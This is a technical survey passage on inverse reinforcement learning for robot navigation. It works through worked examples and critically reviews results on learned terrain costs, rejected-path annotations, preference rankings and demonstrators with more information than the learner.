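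The team also replaced the slow sweeps over the grid with a planner called MPPI, which uses a model of the vehicle to simulate many candidate drives and gives higher-reward drives more weight. During training, the planner simulated 2,048 drives at a time, and the team used the weighted drives to predict how often the vehicle would visit each state.

They trained on about an hour of driving and tested on another 15 minutes. The inputs were 12 hand-made lidar features per cell, such as slope and roughness, with no camera images. Path error, roughly the average gap between the planned path and the driver's, was 3.22 for a baseline that treated anything tall as an obstacle and 1.79 for the best networks. But a weighted sum of the same features, also fitted with IRL, scored 1.85, better than another version of the network, which scored 1.97. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning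 the costs from driving, and very little from using a neural network. Another advantage of the networks was that their cost maps changed noticeably with the CVaR level, while those from the weighted sums hardly changed.

On a 1.6 km course, a safety driver had to intervene 7 times with the baseline, 4 times with the risk-seeking version of the learned map, 3 times with the neutral version and 4 times with the cautious version. These counts are so small that a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would happen about a third of the time even if the baseline and the neutral version were equally likely to need help. The CVaR setting affected the route, as the risk-seeking version drove through taller grass and the cautious version went around it. But there was no sign in this trial that caution reduced interventions.

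*Velociraptor* (Triest, Sivaprakasam et al., 2025) then added features from visual foundation models. With about 40 minutes of expert driving and no human labels, it outperformed several baselines that used geometry or terrain classes.

### Learning the map and the costs together

TravSUITE trains one large network to complete the map and predict the costs. The cost of a path $\tau$ is

$$J(\tau) = \sum_{x \in \tau} C(x) + 5\,\lVert x_T - x_G \rVert$$

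where $C(x)$ is the learned cost of a cell and the last term is the distance between the end of the path and the goal. The network minimises the sum of a maximum-entropy path loss and a map-completion loss, with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}}{\partial C} \propto D_E - D_L$$

Here $D_E$ is the demonstrator's state visitation and $D_L$ is that of a path the planner chose using the current costs. Each update lowers the cost of cells the demonstrator drove over and raises it where the planner went instead. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$ measures the error in the predicted terrain shape, terrain scores and image features. Triest and colleagues separately define another loss, which trains a map of safe speeds.

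The weight of 5 on the distance to the goal is fixed by hand. It sets the scale of the costs, much as the step cost of 1 did for the walker at the gate. Because the weight is fixed, the learner doesn't infer how much the driver valued progress. If the driver cared less about progress than the weight implies, the learned terrain costs would have to be higher to compensate.

The data came from roughly four hours of expert driving at two sites, across all four seasons. About 80% was from the first site, and the team used some 60% of that for training, which works out at about two hours. They tested on other areas of the first site and on the whole of the second. These were the path errors, where lower is better:

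| Version | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Large network without map completion | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Small network without map completion | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| Hand-designed cost with tuned coefficients | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| Large network with map completion | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Map completion first, then a separate cost network | 1.30 | 1.38 |

With the same demonstrations, map completion reduced the large network's error from 1.77 to 1.39 at the first site and from 1.54 to 1.40 at the second. Completing only the terrain shape gave most of that improvement, with errors of 1.41 and 1.44. Every version received the foundation-model features as input, so the experiment tests whether predicting those features for hidden cells helps. It doesn't show how much worse the system would do without a camera.

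The hand-designed cost used for comparison applies TerrainNet's formula to the completed maps, with coefficients that the team tuned by IRL. At the second site its error was 1.397, compared with 1.399 for the large network and 1.385 for the separate cost network. The learned map did better at the first site, part of which had supplied the training data. A flexible cost function may partly fit features specific to the training site, while a formula with a few coefficients is less able to do so. But the differences are small and the team doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so this is only a guess. The results show more clearly that the benefit comes from a good terrain map, since a simple formula using one can plan almost as well as a learned cost function.

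Triest similarly argues in his doctoral thesis, *Annotation-Free Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2026), that the hardest part of off-road navigation is building and using a good representation of the robot's surroundings.

### Why demonstrations alone trained the large network poorly

Without map completion, the large network did worse than the small one at both sites. Each demonstration provides a training signal in very few of the map's cells. A demonstration is a 50 m stretch of driving, and a vehicle 2 m wide covers about 100 square metres in that distance, or 1% of the map. The planner's path covers about another 1%. Every other cell has a visitation difference of zero, like the corners of the small grid. As the planner improves, its path overlaps more with the driver's, and the two visitations cancel where they overlap, leaving even less signal.

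Map completion gives the network far more to learn from. Every cell the vehicle eventually saw up close has a target for its terrain shape, 16 terrain scores and 32 image features. To predict these, the network has to learn to recognise trails, bushes and slopes, including ones nobody drove over. The demonstrations are then needed only to learn how much reward to assign to each.

Several different cost maps can also fit the same sparse demonstrations. Triest and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same data could learn meaningfully different cost maps. A larger network has more ways to fit the driven cells while giving the rest arbitrary costs, which may be why the small network did better.

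Researchers had noticed this problem much earlier. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, trained a network to reproduce a hand-made cost function, then refined the network with IRL. This gives the unvisited cells sensible starting values. However, unlike map completion, which needs only the recorded drives, this method requires somebody to write the cost function, and any mistakes in it may remain wherever no demonstration corrects them.

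### A 1.4 km drive in snow

The team tested four versions on a full-size all-terrain vehicle, on a snowy 1.4 km course at the first site. A safety operator took over if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The collisions in this table are also included in the interventions:

| Version | Interventions | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network without map completion | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
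| Hand-designed cost with tuned coefficients | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Large network with map completion | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| The same network with risk-aware costs | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

The whole trial had only eight interventions, so even the largest contrast, 4 against 1, is weak evidence. If two versions were equally likely to need help, five interventions would split at least that unevenly 38% of the time. The paper's abstract reports 80% fewer navigation errors, a figure that seems to add collisions to interventions and so count each collision twice. Interventions alone fell by 75%, from 4 to 1. The hand-designed cost also needed just one intervention and was the fastest of the four.

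On one occasion, the team had placed traffic cones on the trail, and the training data contained none. The large network without risk-aware costs planned a path straight through them, and the hand-designed formula also underestimated their cost. The risk-aware version went around them on the grass. This version works much like the 2023 ensemble, except that a single network predicts a probability for each of 32 cost levels in every cell. It predicted a wide spread of possible costs for the cones, and CVaR gave more weight to the high ones. The system also becomes more cautious as the vehicle speeds up and less cautious when it is barely moving, so that it doesn't get stuck. This example shows how the mechanism is meant to work, but one success can't establish how reliably it recognises unfamiliar objects.

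### Rewards for moving among people

The rewards along a trail change little from one moment to the next, but the best place to stand near a doorway depends on who is about to come through it. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce a new reward map every 0.2 seconds as a robot and a person approached a narrow doorway from opposite sides. They call the method S-MEDIRL, for smooth maximum entropy deep IRL.

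The network receives an overhead colour image of a 6 by 6 m area, divided into 60 by 60 cells. It also receives the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The robot can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Training compares the demonstrator's next ten steps with the path the current reward map would produce.

Because there were only 15 demonstrations, the team added variations that started from six random positions near the robot's real one. They also had to mark where the demonstrator had paused for three seconds or more. Without these marks, a ten-step path on the grid would make a waiting robot appear to move, and the training data would contain no examples of waiting.

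The extra paths left isolated cells with unusually high or low rewards, where the robot could get stuck. A smoothing loss reduces these by penalising differences between neighbouring cells $p$ and $q$:

$$(r_p - r_q)^2 \; e^{-\lVert p-q \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_s^2} \; e^{-(r_p - r_q)^2 / 2\sigma_c^2}$$

The last factor preserves sharp edges. With $\sigma_c = 1$, and ignoring the distance factor, the penalty is 0.61 for a reward difference of 1 but only 0.005 for a difference of 4. The loss can therefore smooth out small irregularities without blurring the boundary between a doorway and a wall.

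The team tested the robot in simulation on 13 new combinations of start and goal positions, with five runs of each. The simulated person never gave way. ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance method, got stuck in 10 of the 13 cases when it followed the shortest path. S-MEDIRL succeeded in about 92% of runs. Maximum-entropy deep IRL without the smoothing loss succeeded in about 82%, as did a version of ORCA with a rule that sent the robot back to its starting position after a deadlock. When that rule worked, the robot took about 30 seconds longer than with the IRL methods. The IRL robots usually waited to one side before a deadlock could develop.

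The difference between 92% and 82% is about 7 runs out of 65, and repeated runs of the same layout are not independent. All the tests took place at the same doorway as the demonstrations. Because the network receives the robot's goal and both past paths, its map may partly encode where to go next at this doorway instead of a general preference for leaving people room. Testing at a different doorway would help distinguish these possibilities. A real robot would also need a way to produce the view from above, which the simulator provided.

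Learned rewards are not yet the standard choice for this problem. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses a hand-written reward with a term for yielding to pedestrians who cross the robot's path, and sets the coefficients through preliminary training runs. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) learns paths directly from recordings of people, without a reward. Its robot can imitate how people give way, but when it fails to, an engineer has no reward map to inspect.

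## Learning from paths the demonstrator would reject

Good demonstrations show a learner where to go, but seldom which features of the scene influenced the route. Suppose an operator drives a delivery robot along pavements for an hour and never crosses a kerb. The operator may have avoided the kerb because the wheels can't climb it or because of the traffic beyond it, or may have had no reason to cross because every destination lay straight ahead. All three explanations fit the recordings, but they imply different behaviour at a corner where the shortest route drops off the kerb.

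IRL itself generates some negative evidence by penalising cells that only the planner visits, but this affects the kerb only if the current reward map sends the planner over it. On a straight stretch the planner stays on the pavement, so the kerb keeps whatever reward the network gives to concrete in general. CREStE reports that straight paths dominated its recordings, and suggests that this may be why a cloned policy struggled to learn what makes a driver turn aside.

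One remedy is to also train on *counterfactual paths*, which are alternative routes between the same endpoints that a person has marked as unacceptable.

### Marking the bad routes

The training procedure in *CREStE* has six steps:

1. *Train an image encoder and freeze it.* The encoder turns one camera image and sparse lidar depth into a bird's-eye-view map. Each cell gets 65 numbers describing fixed objects, moving objects and the height of the ground. The encoder learns these from the outputs of visual foundation models, and its weights then stay fixed.
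2. *Fit a reward network to the demonstrations.* This much smaller network, with 0.5 million parameters against the encoder's 25.5 million, converts the 65 numbers into a reward for each cell. At this stage it learns only from the demonstrator's paths.
3. *Look for disagreements.* A planner uses the new reward map to find a route between the endpoints of each demonstration. The team keeps the scenes where this route differs from the demonstrator's.
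4. *Generate alternatives.* For each of these scenes, a program picks three points along the demonstrator's path, shifts them sideways at random and draws a smooth route through them. It makes ten such routes, half on each side.
5. *Ask a person.* An annotator sees the routes next to the camera image and an overhead view, and marks the bad ones. One to five marked routes per scene were enough to improve the reward noticeably.
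6. *Retrain.* The reward network starts again from scratch, this time with both the demonstrations and the marked routes. The team then returns to step 3, and stops when the planned routes match the operator's preferences.

The encoder is frozen, so the annotator's marks can change only the reward network. If the encoder gives a kerb the same 65 numbers as the paving beside it, the reward network will give them the same reward, however much the annotator marks.

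### One objective with two familiar extremes

Let $J^E$ be the total discounted reward expected along the demonstrator's paths, $J^S$ the total along the rejected paths, and $J^\pi$ the total along the paths of the current policy $\pi$. The reward network, with weights $\phi$, and the policy pull in opposite directions on

$$\min_\pi \max_\phi \; J^E(r_\phi) - \left[\alpha\, J^S(r_\phi) + (1-\alpha)\, J^\pi(r_\phi)\right]$$

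The mixing weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the rejected paths from the reward's objective, leaving $J^E - J^\pi$. This is Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, where the reward is trained to widen the gap between demonstrator and learner while the policy is trained to close it. At $\alpha = 1$ the objective is $J^E - J^S$, which no longer includes the policy. The reward then only has to score the demonstrator's path above the rejected ones, which is preference learning. The team used $\alpha = 0$ for the first fit and $\alpha = 0.5$ for retraining.

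A small example shows why a mixture helps. The demonstrator crosses ten cells of pavement. The planner cuts a corner over three cells of grass, and the annotator rejects a route that drops off the kerb into the road and climbs back. If the reward is a weighted sum of these cell counts, with no discounting, the objective pushes the weights as follows:

| Ground | Demonstrator | Planner | Rejected route | Push at α = 0 | Push at α = 0.5 | Push at α = 1 |
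|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 10 | 7 | 6 | +3 | +3.5 | +4 |
| Grass | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Kerb | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The learner needs the demonstrations to correct its mistake about grass, which it currently drives over, and the rejected route to learn about the kerb. Training on both corrects both mistakes. It still doesn't establish whether the annotator objected to the kerb or the road, but a second rejected route that clips the kerb and comes straight back would lower the kerb's weight without changing the road's.

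The team derive the objective from a softmax choice between two options, the demonstrator's behaviour and the mixture in square brackets. The probability of preferring the demonstrator is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(J^E - \alpha J^S - (1-\alpha) J^\pi\right)}}$$

They then make two simplifications. First, they fix $\alpha$, although the derivation requires the $\alpha$ that makes the preference hardest to satisfy, which would put all the weight on whichever of $J^S$ and $J^\pi$ is currently higher. Second, they maximise the difference in the exponent directly instead of $P$. With the softmax, the gradient with respect to the weights becomes small once the demonstrator's path is well ahead. At a lead of 4, it is about 2% of the difference in cell counts. Without the softmax, the gradient does not shrink as the lead grows, and multiplying every reward by ten makes the objective ten times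 larger. Something else has to limit the rewards, and their training includes a regularisation term that can do so.

The method ignores the routes that the annotator leaves unmarked. An accepted route along the other edge of the pavement, for example, would show that the robot needn't copy the demonstrator's exact path. CREStE suggests using fuller preferences of this kind in future.

### Tests on city streets

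The training data came from three hours of driving through parks, city centres, residential streets and campuses. The team tested a wheeled robot on five routes of about 100 m, two of them in places that appeared in the training data. The robot had a camera, lidar and a phone for rough positioning. It drove each route twice with each method. The table gives interventions per 100 m. PACER, the strongest competing method according to the team, predicts terrain costs from an overhead image and a stated order of preference among surfaces.

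| Site | In training data? | PACER | Without counterfactual paths | With counterfactual paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock North | Yes | 9.42 | 9.20 | 4.60 |
| Woolridge Square | Yes | 8.83 | 6.12 | 0.00 |
| Sherlock South | No | 7.67 | 2.41 | 0.86 |
| Trader Joe's | No | 17.93 | 10.49 | 3.73 |
| Hemphill Park | No | 9.47 | 8.57 | 0.00 |

Counterfactual paths reduced the average intervention rate by 70% at the two familiar sites. The paper reports a 69% reduction at the three unfamiliar sites, but its own figures give 79%. These rates amount to about 74 interventions without counterfactual paths and 18 with them over roughly a kilometre of driving, which is far more evidence than TravSUITE's off-road trial provided.

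The team also tested versions without the part of the encoder that fills in the map. Averaged over the five sites, the robot needed 10.9 interventions per 100 m with neither improvement, 7.4 with the filled-in map alone, 4.2 with counterfactual paths alone and 1.8 with both. So the counterfactual paths contributed more than the filled-in map. A planner that used only geometry averaged 10.8, about the same as PACER.

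These comparisons don't hold human effort constant. The full system had extra labels, concentrated on scenes where the first reward map had gone wrong. A few more demonstrations in similar places might also have helped, and the experiment can't show which would be the better use of an operator's time. Interventions also depend on the operator's judgement. Operators stepped in when the robot strayed from ordinary preferences, such as staying on the pavement, and they may step in sooner for one version than another if they know which is running.

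On a longer route, CREStE drove 1,919 m with one intervention, while PACER needed 48 in 1,345 m before it ran out of time. The team didn't test CREStE without counterfactual paths on this route, so we can infer little from the difference about how much those paths helped. The route was probably also easier than the short ones, since at its average rate on those, CREStE would have needed about 35 interventions over the same distance.

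At a sixth, short site, the team compared sensor setups over five runs per setup. The robot needed 0.76 interventions per 100 m with camera and lidar, and 1.38 with a single camera. The rates varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.90), but the team also saw glare spoil the camera-only maps.

### The balance that nobody learned

The reward map scores only the terrain, so CREStE's planner also has to account for where the robot is going. At each moment, the planner compares 31 arcs by adding two penalties for each, one from the learned map and one for the distance between the end of the arc and the next waypoint. The team set the weight of the distance penalty by hand to one tenth that of the map penalty.

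The route can depend on this number. Suppose an arc over a lawn has a learned cost of 3.0 and ends 1 m from the waypoint, while an arc around the lawn has a learned cost of 2.5 and ends 4 m away. If each metre from the waypoint adds 0.1, the totals are 3.1 and 2.9, and the robot goes around. If each metre adds 0.2, they are 3.2 and 3.3, and it crosses the lawn. The reward map is the same in both cases. As in TravSUITE, the learner doesn't infer how long a detour the demonstrator would accept.

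The planner also rescales the map's costs to run from 0 to 1. If it rescales each map separately, the worst ground in view always has a cost of 1, whether it is a wall or slightly rough grass, so the real balance shifts from scene to scene. The team acknowledge that the hand-set weight is a limitation, particularly where guidance towards the goal is sporadic.

Every method in the street tests relied partly on the same separate module, which used geometry to prevent serious collisions. The results therefore show that counterfactual paths taught the robot where people would like it to drive, but not that the reward map alone would keep it from hitting obstacles. The map also comes from a single moment, so the robot has no memory to help it get out of a dead end or negotiate with a pedestrian.

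### Ranking the alternatives

Marking a path as bad is a coarse judgement. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) uses annotators' answers about the robot's immediate options to rank 25 combinations of speed and turning rate. For each camera frame, annotators say whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it is in danger or behaving badly. They can carry their answers forward until the scene changes, which made it practical to label about 107,000 frames from SCAND, a set of recordings of people steering robots around a university campus. The team added 33,000 frames of their own, including frames from about 100 short runs that they cut off just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour.

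A formula turns the answers into a ranking. Actions near the operator's recorded action normally score highest, and the answers tilt the scores towards one side or the other. If the annotator reports danger, a slower action with a sharp turn usually replaces the recorded one at the top. (As printed, the formula also multiplies all the scores in a dangerous frame by a negative number. This would push the actions most similar to the safe one towards the bottom of the ranking, so the code may work differently.)

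The reward model takes an image and an action and outputs a single number $\theta$. Training makes the observed rankings probable under the Plackett–Luce model, which applies the softmax repeatedly, first to choose the best action, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n} e^{\theta_k}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the reward of the action in place $j$. For three actions with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is $0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$.

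Seneviratne's team used the reward to train policies from recorded data, then drove a wheeled robot through three scenarios ten times each. The table gives the number of successful runs for two of these policies, which used different training algorithms (IQL and TD3-BC), alongside two methods that had the benefit of lidar:

| Scenario | Lidar planner | Hand-written reward, IQL | Learned reward, IQL | Learned reward, TD3-BC |
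|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor crossing | 8 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Pavement in low light | 10 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Hallway with glass walls | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The learned reward clearly helped in the hallway, where lidar failed to detect the glass. Elsewhere the ordinary lidar planner did just as well. The last two columns use the same reward but have very different success rates, so a low success rate needn't mean that the reward is wrong. No comparison leaves out the unsafe runs or the question about danger, so we don't know how much of the gain came from negative evidence. As with CREStE, engineers set the balance between the learned reward and the goal by hand. Here each had a weight of one fifth, and facing the goal had a larger weight. The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view.

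In *CHOP*, the same group (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) went on to compare whole paths. They showed annotators four paths for each of 187,920 camera images, in pairs, for 1.1 million comparisons in total. The four were the recorded path, two rotated copies of it, and one that went towards whichever side the annotator thought better. Unlike in CREStE, annotators could prefer another path to the recorded one, which matters when the operator steered clumsily or a lag in the controls took the robot somewhere unintended.

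The team used the comparisons to fine-tune three existing navigation policies and ran each version 15 times on a four-legged robot with no separate obstacle avoidance. The policies tuned on recorded paths reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs, compared with 22 for those tuned to imitate the preferred paths and 25 for those tuned with a reward learned from the comparisons. Most of the gain in success therefore came from having better paths to copy. The learned reward made more difference to safety. Collisions and safety interventions fell from 0.96 per run to 0.53 with imitation and 0.21 with the reward. This drop is better evidence than the success rate that a robot can learn to avoid obstacles from human judgements about rejected paths.

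### Learning from collisions

A robot can also collect its own failures. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on recordings of a simulated robot, nine tenths from successful trips and one tenth from trips that ended in a collision. The simulator detects the collisions, so no annotators are needed. The designers wrote the reward, so this isn't IRL, and the robot used lidar instead of a camera. But the study shows how bad examples can do harm if a learner treats them like good ones.

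IQL, the method they started from, estimates each recorded action's advantage $A$, which is how much better or worse the action is than usual. It then trains the policy to imitate every recorded action with a weight of $e^{\beta A}$, which is never zero. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of −1 still gets a weight of 0.37, so the policy partly imitates the moves that led to a crash. Wang and colleagues used the collisions only to estimate values, and let the policy imitate only successful trips.

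| Training | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| IQL, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| IQL, successes and collisions mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| IQL, collisions used only for values | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Mixing everything together did worst, as the explanation predicts. Using the collision data properly led to 1.4 percentage points fewer collisions than training on successes alone, a gain smaller than the variation between trials. CREStE avoids the problem in a similar way, using rejected paths to change the reward map but never training the robot to follow them.

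### Which bad paths are worth having?

Random sideways shifts are an inefficient way to find out what someone dislikes, since many of the resulting paths differ in ways that don't matter. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the paths more deliberately. It keeps a posterior over reward weights, draws several contrasting candidates from it and plans the best path for each. The person then chooses between the two paths whose comparison should reduce uncertainty about the weights most. CRED can also change the scene. If every street on the map is paved, comparing routes can't reveal what someone thinks of gravel, so CRED generates a hypothetical version of the map with one gravel street and has the person compare routes again.

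In a delivery task, 25 people each answered six such questions. The median correlation between the learned rewards and the intended ones was 0.78, compared with 0.57 for random routes over randomly chosen surfaces. The experimenters had set the intended rewards themselves by telling people what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt roads. The method also took the surface of every street as input, so it would need something like CREStE's encoder to work from a camera.

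Realistic failures may not be necessary. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compares four sources of failures for training a robot arm's reward model: an operator guiding the arm through mistakes, the robot's own attempts, videos of people failing by hand, and scripted failures in a simulated copy of the scene. After further training with the original reward model, the arm succeeded in 40% of trials on average over three tasks. With models adapted using the different sources, it succeeded in 60% to 73%. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best average, but the sources that take less work came close. The adapted models also saw successful demonstrations of the same tasks, so the failures may not account for all of the improvement. Scripted failures take the least work. For a pavement robot, they could come from a script that drives it off the kerb in a simulated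 street, with no annotator needed to mark the path as bad.

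## Demonstrators and learners that see only part of the scene

A walker can reach a gate in 6 steps through an alley or in 10 along the street. The alley is round a blind corner, and the walker takes the street because the alley might be blocked. An observer with a full map knows that the alley was open and, assuming the walker knew this too, concludes that the walker dislikes the alley enough to walk 4 extra steps.

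Suppose any barrier would stand 4 steps into the alley. A walker who met it would have to come back and take the street after all, for a total of 18 steps. Let $p$ be the walker's probability that the alley is open, and $w$ any real dislike of the alley, measured in steps. The alley's expected cost then exceeds the street's by

$$\Delta = 6p + 18(1-p) + w - 10 = 8 - 12p + w$$

If the walker takes the street 9 times in 10, the softmax choice model with $\beta = 1$ gives $\Delta = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so $w = 12p - 5.8$. An observer who assumes the walker knew the alley was open infers a dislike of 6.2 steps, while one who assumes the walker gave it even odds of being open infers only 0.2. More trips of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same choices.

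Different combinations of belief and reward can produce the same choices, because choices depend on expected value, which is the product of the two. A hazard that seems half as likely but twice as bad has the same effect on the route. To separate belief from reward, an experimenter can change what the walker knows without changing the rewards. A mirror that shows an open alley sets $p$ to 1. A walker with a dislike of 6.2 would still take the street 90% of the time, while one with a dislike of 0.2 would take it about 2% of the time. The experimenter can also change how many steps a wrong guess wastes. If walkers know that any barrier would be one step into the alley, the walker who gave even odds takes the street only 31% of the time, while the one who dislikes the alley still takes it 90% of the time.

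The problem is easiest when the demonstrator and the learner have the same observations. The learner can then let the reward depend on everything observed so far. In other cases, one sees more than the other. If the demonstrator is a planning program with the complete map, for example, some of its choices will depend on things missing from the learner's data. The learner can also see more than the demonstrator.

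### Learning costs on a growing map

*Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration in Partially Observable Environments* (Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov, 2020) presents a method for this last case. The robot builds a map as it moves, a neural network turns the map into costs, and a planner finds the lowest-cost path to the goal. Training adjusts both the mapping step and the cost network so that the planner's next move matches the demonstrator's.

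The map stores the log-odds $h_j$ that cell $j$ contains an obstacle. When a lidar beam returns from a distance $z$, the method updates each cell along the beam by

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \psi\,(d_j - z) - h_{0}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance to the cell's centre, $h_0$ is the prior log-odds and $\psi$ is a learned number. Cells well beyond the return keep their old values, because the beam never reached them. Take $\psi = 5$, a prior of even odds and a return from 2.6 cells away. The cell centred at distance 2 now has a 5% chance of being occupied and the one at distance 3 has an 88% chance, while the one at distance 4 stays at 50%. A second identical reading would raise the 88% to 98%.

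The planner is A\*, a standard search algorithm that expands the most promising cells first. It works backwards from the goal and stops once it knows the exact cost from each of the robot's possible next positions. Deep maximum-entropy IRL instead sweeps over the whole grid, most of which the robot has never seen. Let $C(u)$ be the cost of the cheapest path that begins with move $u$. The method assumes that the demonstrator picks $u$ with probability $\pi(u) \propto e^{-C(u)}$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the cost of cell $x$ is

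$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c(x)} = \mu_{u^*}(x) - \sum_u \pi(u)\, \mu_u(x)$$

Here $u^*$ is the demonstrated move, and $\mu_u(x)$ is 1 if the cheapest path beginning with $u$ crosses cell $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is a *subgradient*, which serves as a gradient even where two paths tie and the cheapest cost has a kink. The planner has already found the paths, so the formula needs no further computation. (The published version has the opposite sign, which would make the demonstrated path more expensive. This is presumably a slip in the write-up.)

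For example, a car can cut a corner over 2 cells of road and 2 of pavement, or stay on the road for 5 cells. Every cell starts with a cost of 1, so the shortcut costs 4 and the road route costs 5. The model gives the road route a probability of 27%, but the demonstrator takes it. If all cells of one type share a cost, the gradient is $0.73 \times (5 - 2) = 2.19$ for road and $0.73 \times (0 - 2) = -1.46$ for pavement. With a step size of 0.1, the cost of road falls to 0.78 and the cost of pavement rises to 1.15, which raises the probability of the road route to 49%.

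The 2020 map recorded only obstacles. In a follow-up, *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration with Semantic Observations*, the same team gave each map cell a probability for each of several classes, such as road, pavement and building, and tested this version in CARLA, a driving simulator. A longer paper, *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning*, added grid worlds with different kinds of terrain and a new CARLA test. The baseline throughout was DeepMaxEnt, the deep maximum-entropy method from 2015 and 2016, which keeps no explicit map. The path gap measures how far the robot strayed from the demonstrator's route.

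| Test | Success, DeepMaxEnt | Success, mapping method | Path gap, DeepMaxEnt | Path gap, mapping method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 16 × 16 grid | 90.9% | 96.7% | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Obstacles, 100 × 100 grid | 31.1% | 90.1% | 6.528 | 1.196 |
| Terrain types, 64 × 64 grid | 86.3% | 95.6% | 2.305 | 1.097 |
| CARLA, first test | 92% | 91% | 4.521 | 3.036 |
| CARLA, second test | 89% | 93% | 4.331 | 2.538 |

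The method also planned faster on the 100 × 100 grid, taking 0.6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while DeepMaxEnt's sweeps took 14 milliseconds on a graphics card.

These success rates are probably due more to the map than to the learned costs, since a robot can evidently succeed at this task without learning anything about what the demonstrator values. On the 100 × 100 grid, Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov tried a version with costs fixed by hand at 1 for free cells and 100 for obstacles, so training could adjust only the sensor model. It reached the goal every time, though it agreed with the demonstrator on only 42% of moves. The network with learned costs agreed on 95% of moves but reached the goal less often.

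The terrain grids were a better test of the learned costs, because the experimenters had set the true ones: 1 for an empty cell, 0.5 for lawn, 10 for lava and 100 for a wall. They checked by eye that the learned costs were higher for walls and lava than for lawn, but didn't compare the numbers. In the first CARLA test, the network gave a low cost to road ahead of the car, a medium cost to pavement and a high cost to road behind the car. As the team point out, these costs work for reaching the goal. But they can't reflect how the demonstrator values road as a surface, and the difference would show if a new goal were behind the car.

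Both CARLA tests were easier than real driving because there was no other traffic and the simulator's segmentation cameras supplied the class labels, so the learner hardly had to interpret images. The team collected only 100 demonstrations in each town, so the difference between 93% and 89% is about four trips. The smaller path gap, which appeared in both tests, is better evidence that the method imitated the demonstrator more closely.

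### Demonstrators that know too much

The demonstrators in these experiments had more map information than the robot. In the grid worlds, a shortest-path program planned each demonstration on the true map, which extended far beyond the range of the robot's sensor. In CARLA, the simulator's own driving agent searched the full road network.

A robot can perform poorly if it copies a demonstrator that has more information than it does. Suppose a barrier blocks the alley on half of all days, and the demonstrator is a planner that is told each day whether the alley is open. The planner takes the alley when it is open and the street when it isn't, and averages 8 steps. From the corner, the camera image looks the same on both kinds of day. A robot that copies the planner's average behaviour enters the alley half the time, whether or not it is blocked, and averages 11 steps. Always taking the street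 would average 10. If the robot could look round the corner for one extra step, it would average 9, but the planner never demonstrates looking because it already has that information.

No reward map computed from that camera image can explain the planner's behaviour, because the same image gives the same reward map, and so the same policy, whether the alley is open or blocked. A learner that assumed the planner also faced even odds of a blocked alley would wrongly infer an extra reward for the alley worth 2 steps, since only that would make an expected 12 steps through the alley as attractive as 10 steps along the street.

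*RAIL* (2026) gives a general condition for exact copying. What the demonstrator sees must add no information about its action beyond what the learner sees. If this condition fails, the imitation loss has a minimum above zero. At the corner, that minimum is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) per decision, regardless of the network's size or the number of demonstrations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) puts an upper bound on the resulting loss of reward. One term in the bound shrinks as the copying improves, but another vanishes only if the learner's history contains everything the expert saw. Filling in unseen map cells, as TravSUITE does, can help where the visible surroundings are informative about the hidden cells, but they can't reveal whether a barrier that comes and goes at random is present.

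One remedy is to restrict the demonstrator to what the learner can see. *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares two planners as teachers for a robot that searches for objects by camera. One planner knows where the objects are and plans a route to them, while the other searches room by room without knowing their locations. The two students have the same architecture and training settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of what the teacher knew. For a human demonstrator, the equivalent would be to steer the robot using only its camera feed.

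If the recordings include the planner's full map, the learner can infer costs for the ground itself instead of for the camera image. The planner's choices in the alley then fit an ordinary cost of 1 per step, without any added preference or aversion. A robot with a limited view could combine that cost with its own beliefs and determine that looking round the corner is worthwhile. This is an advantage of inferring a reward over copying actions, but it requires a planner that accounts for what the robot might learn on the way. The A\* search in the mapping method can't do this, because it treats the current map as final each time it plans.

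### Mistaking curiosity for a preference

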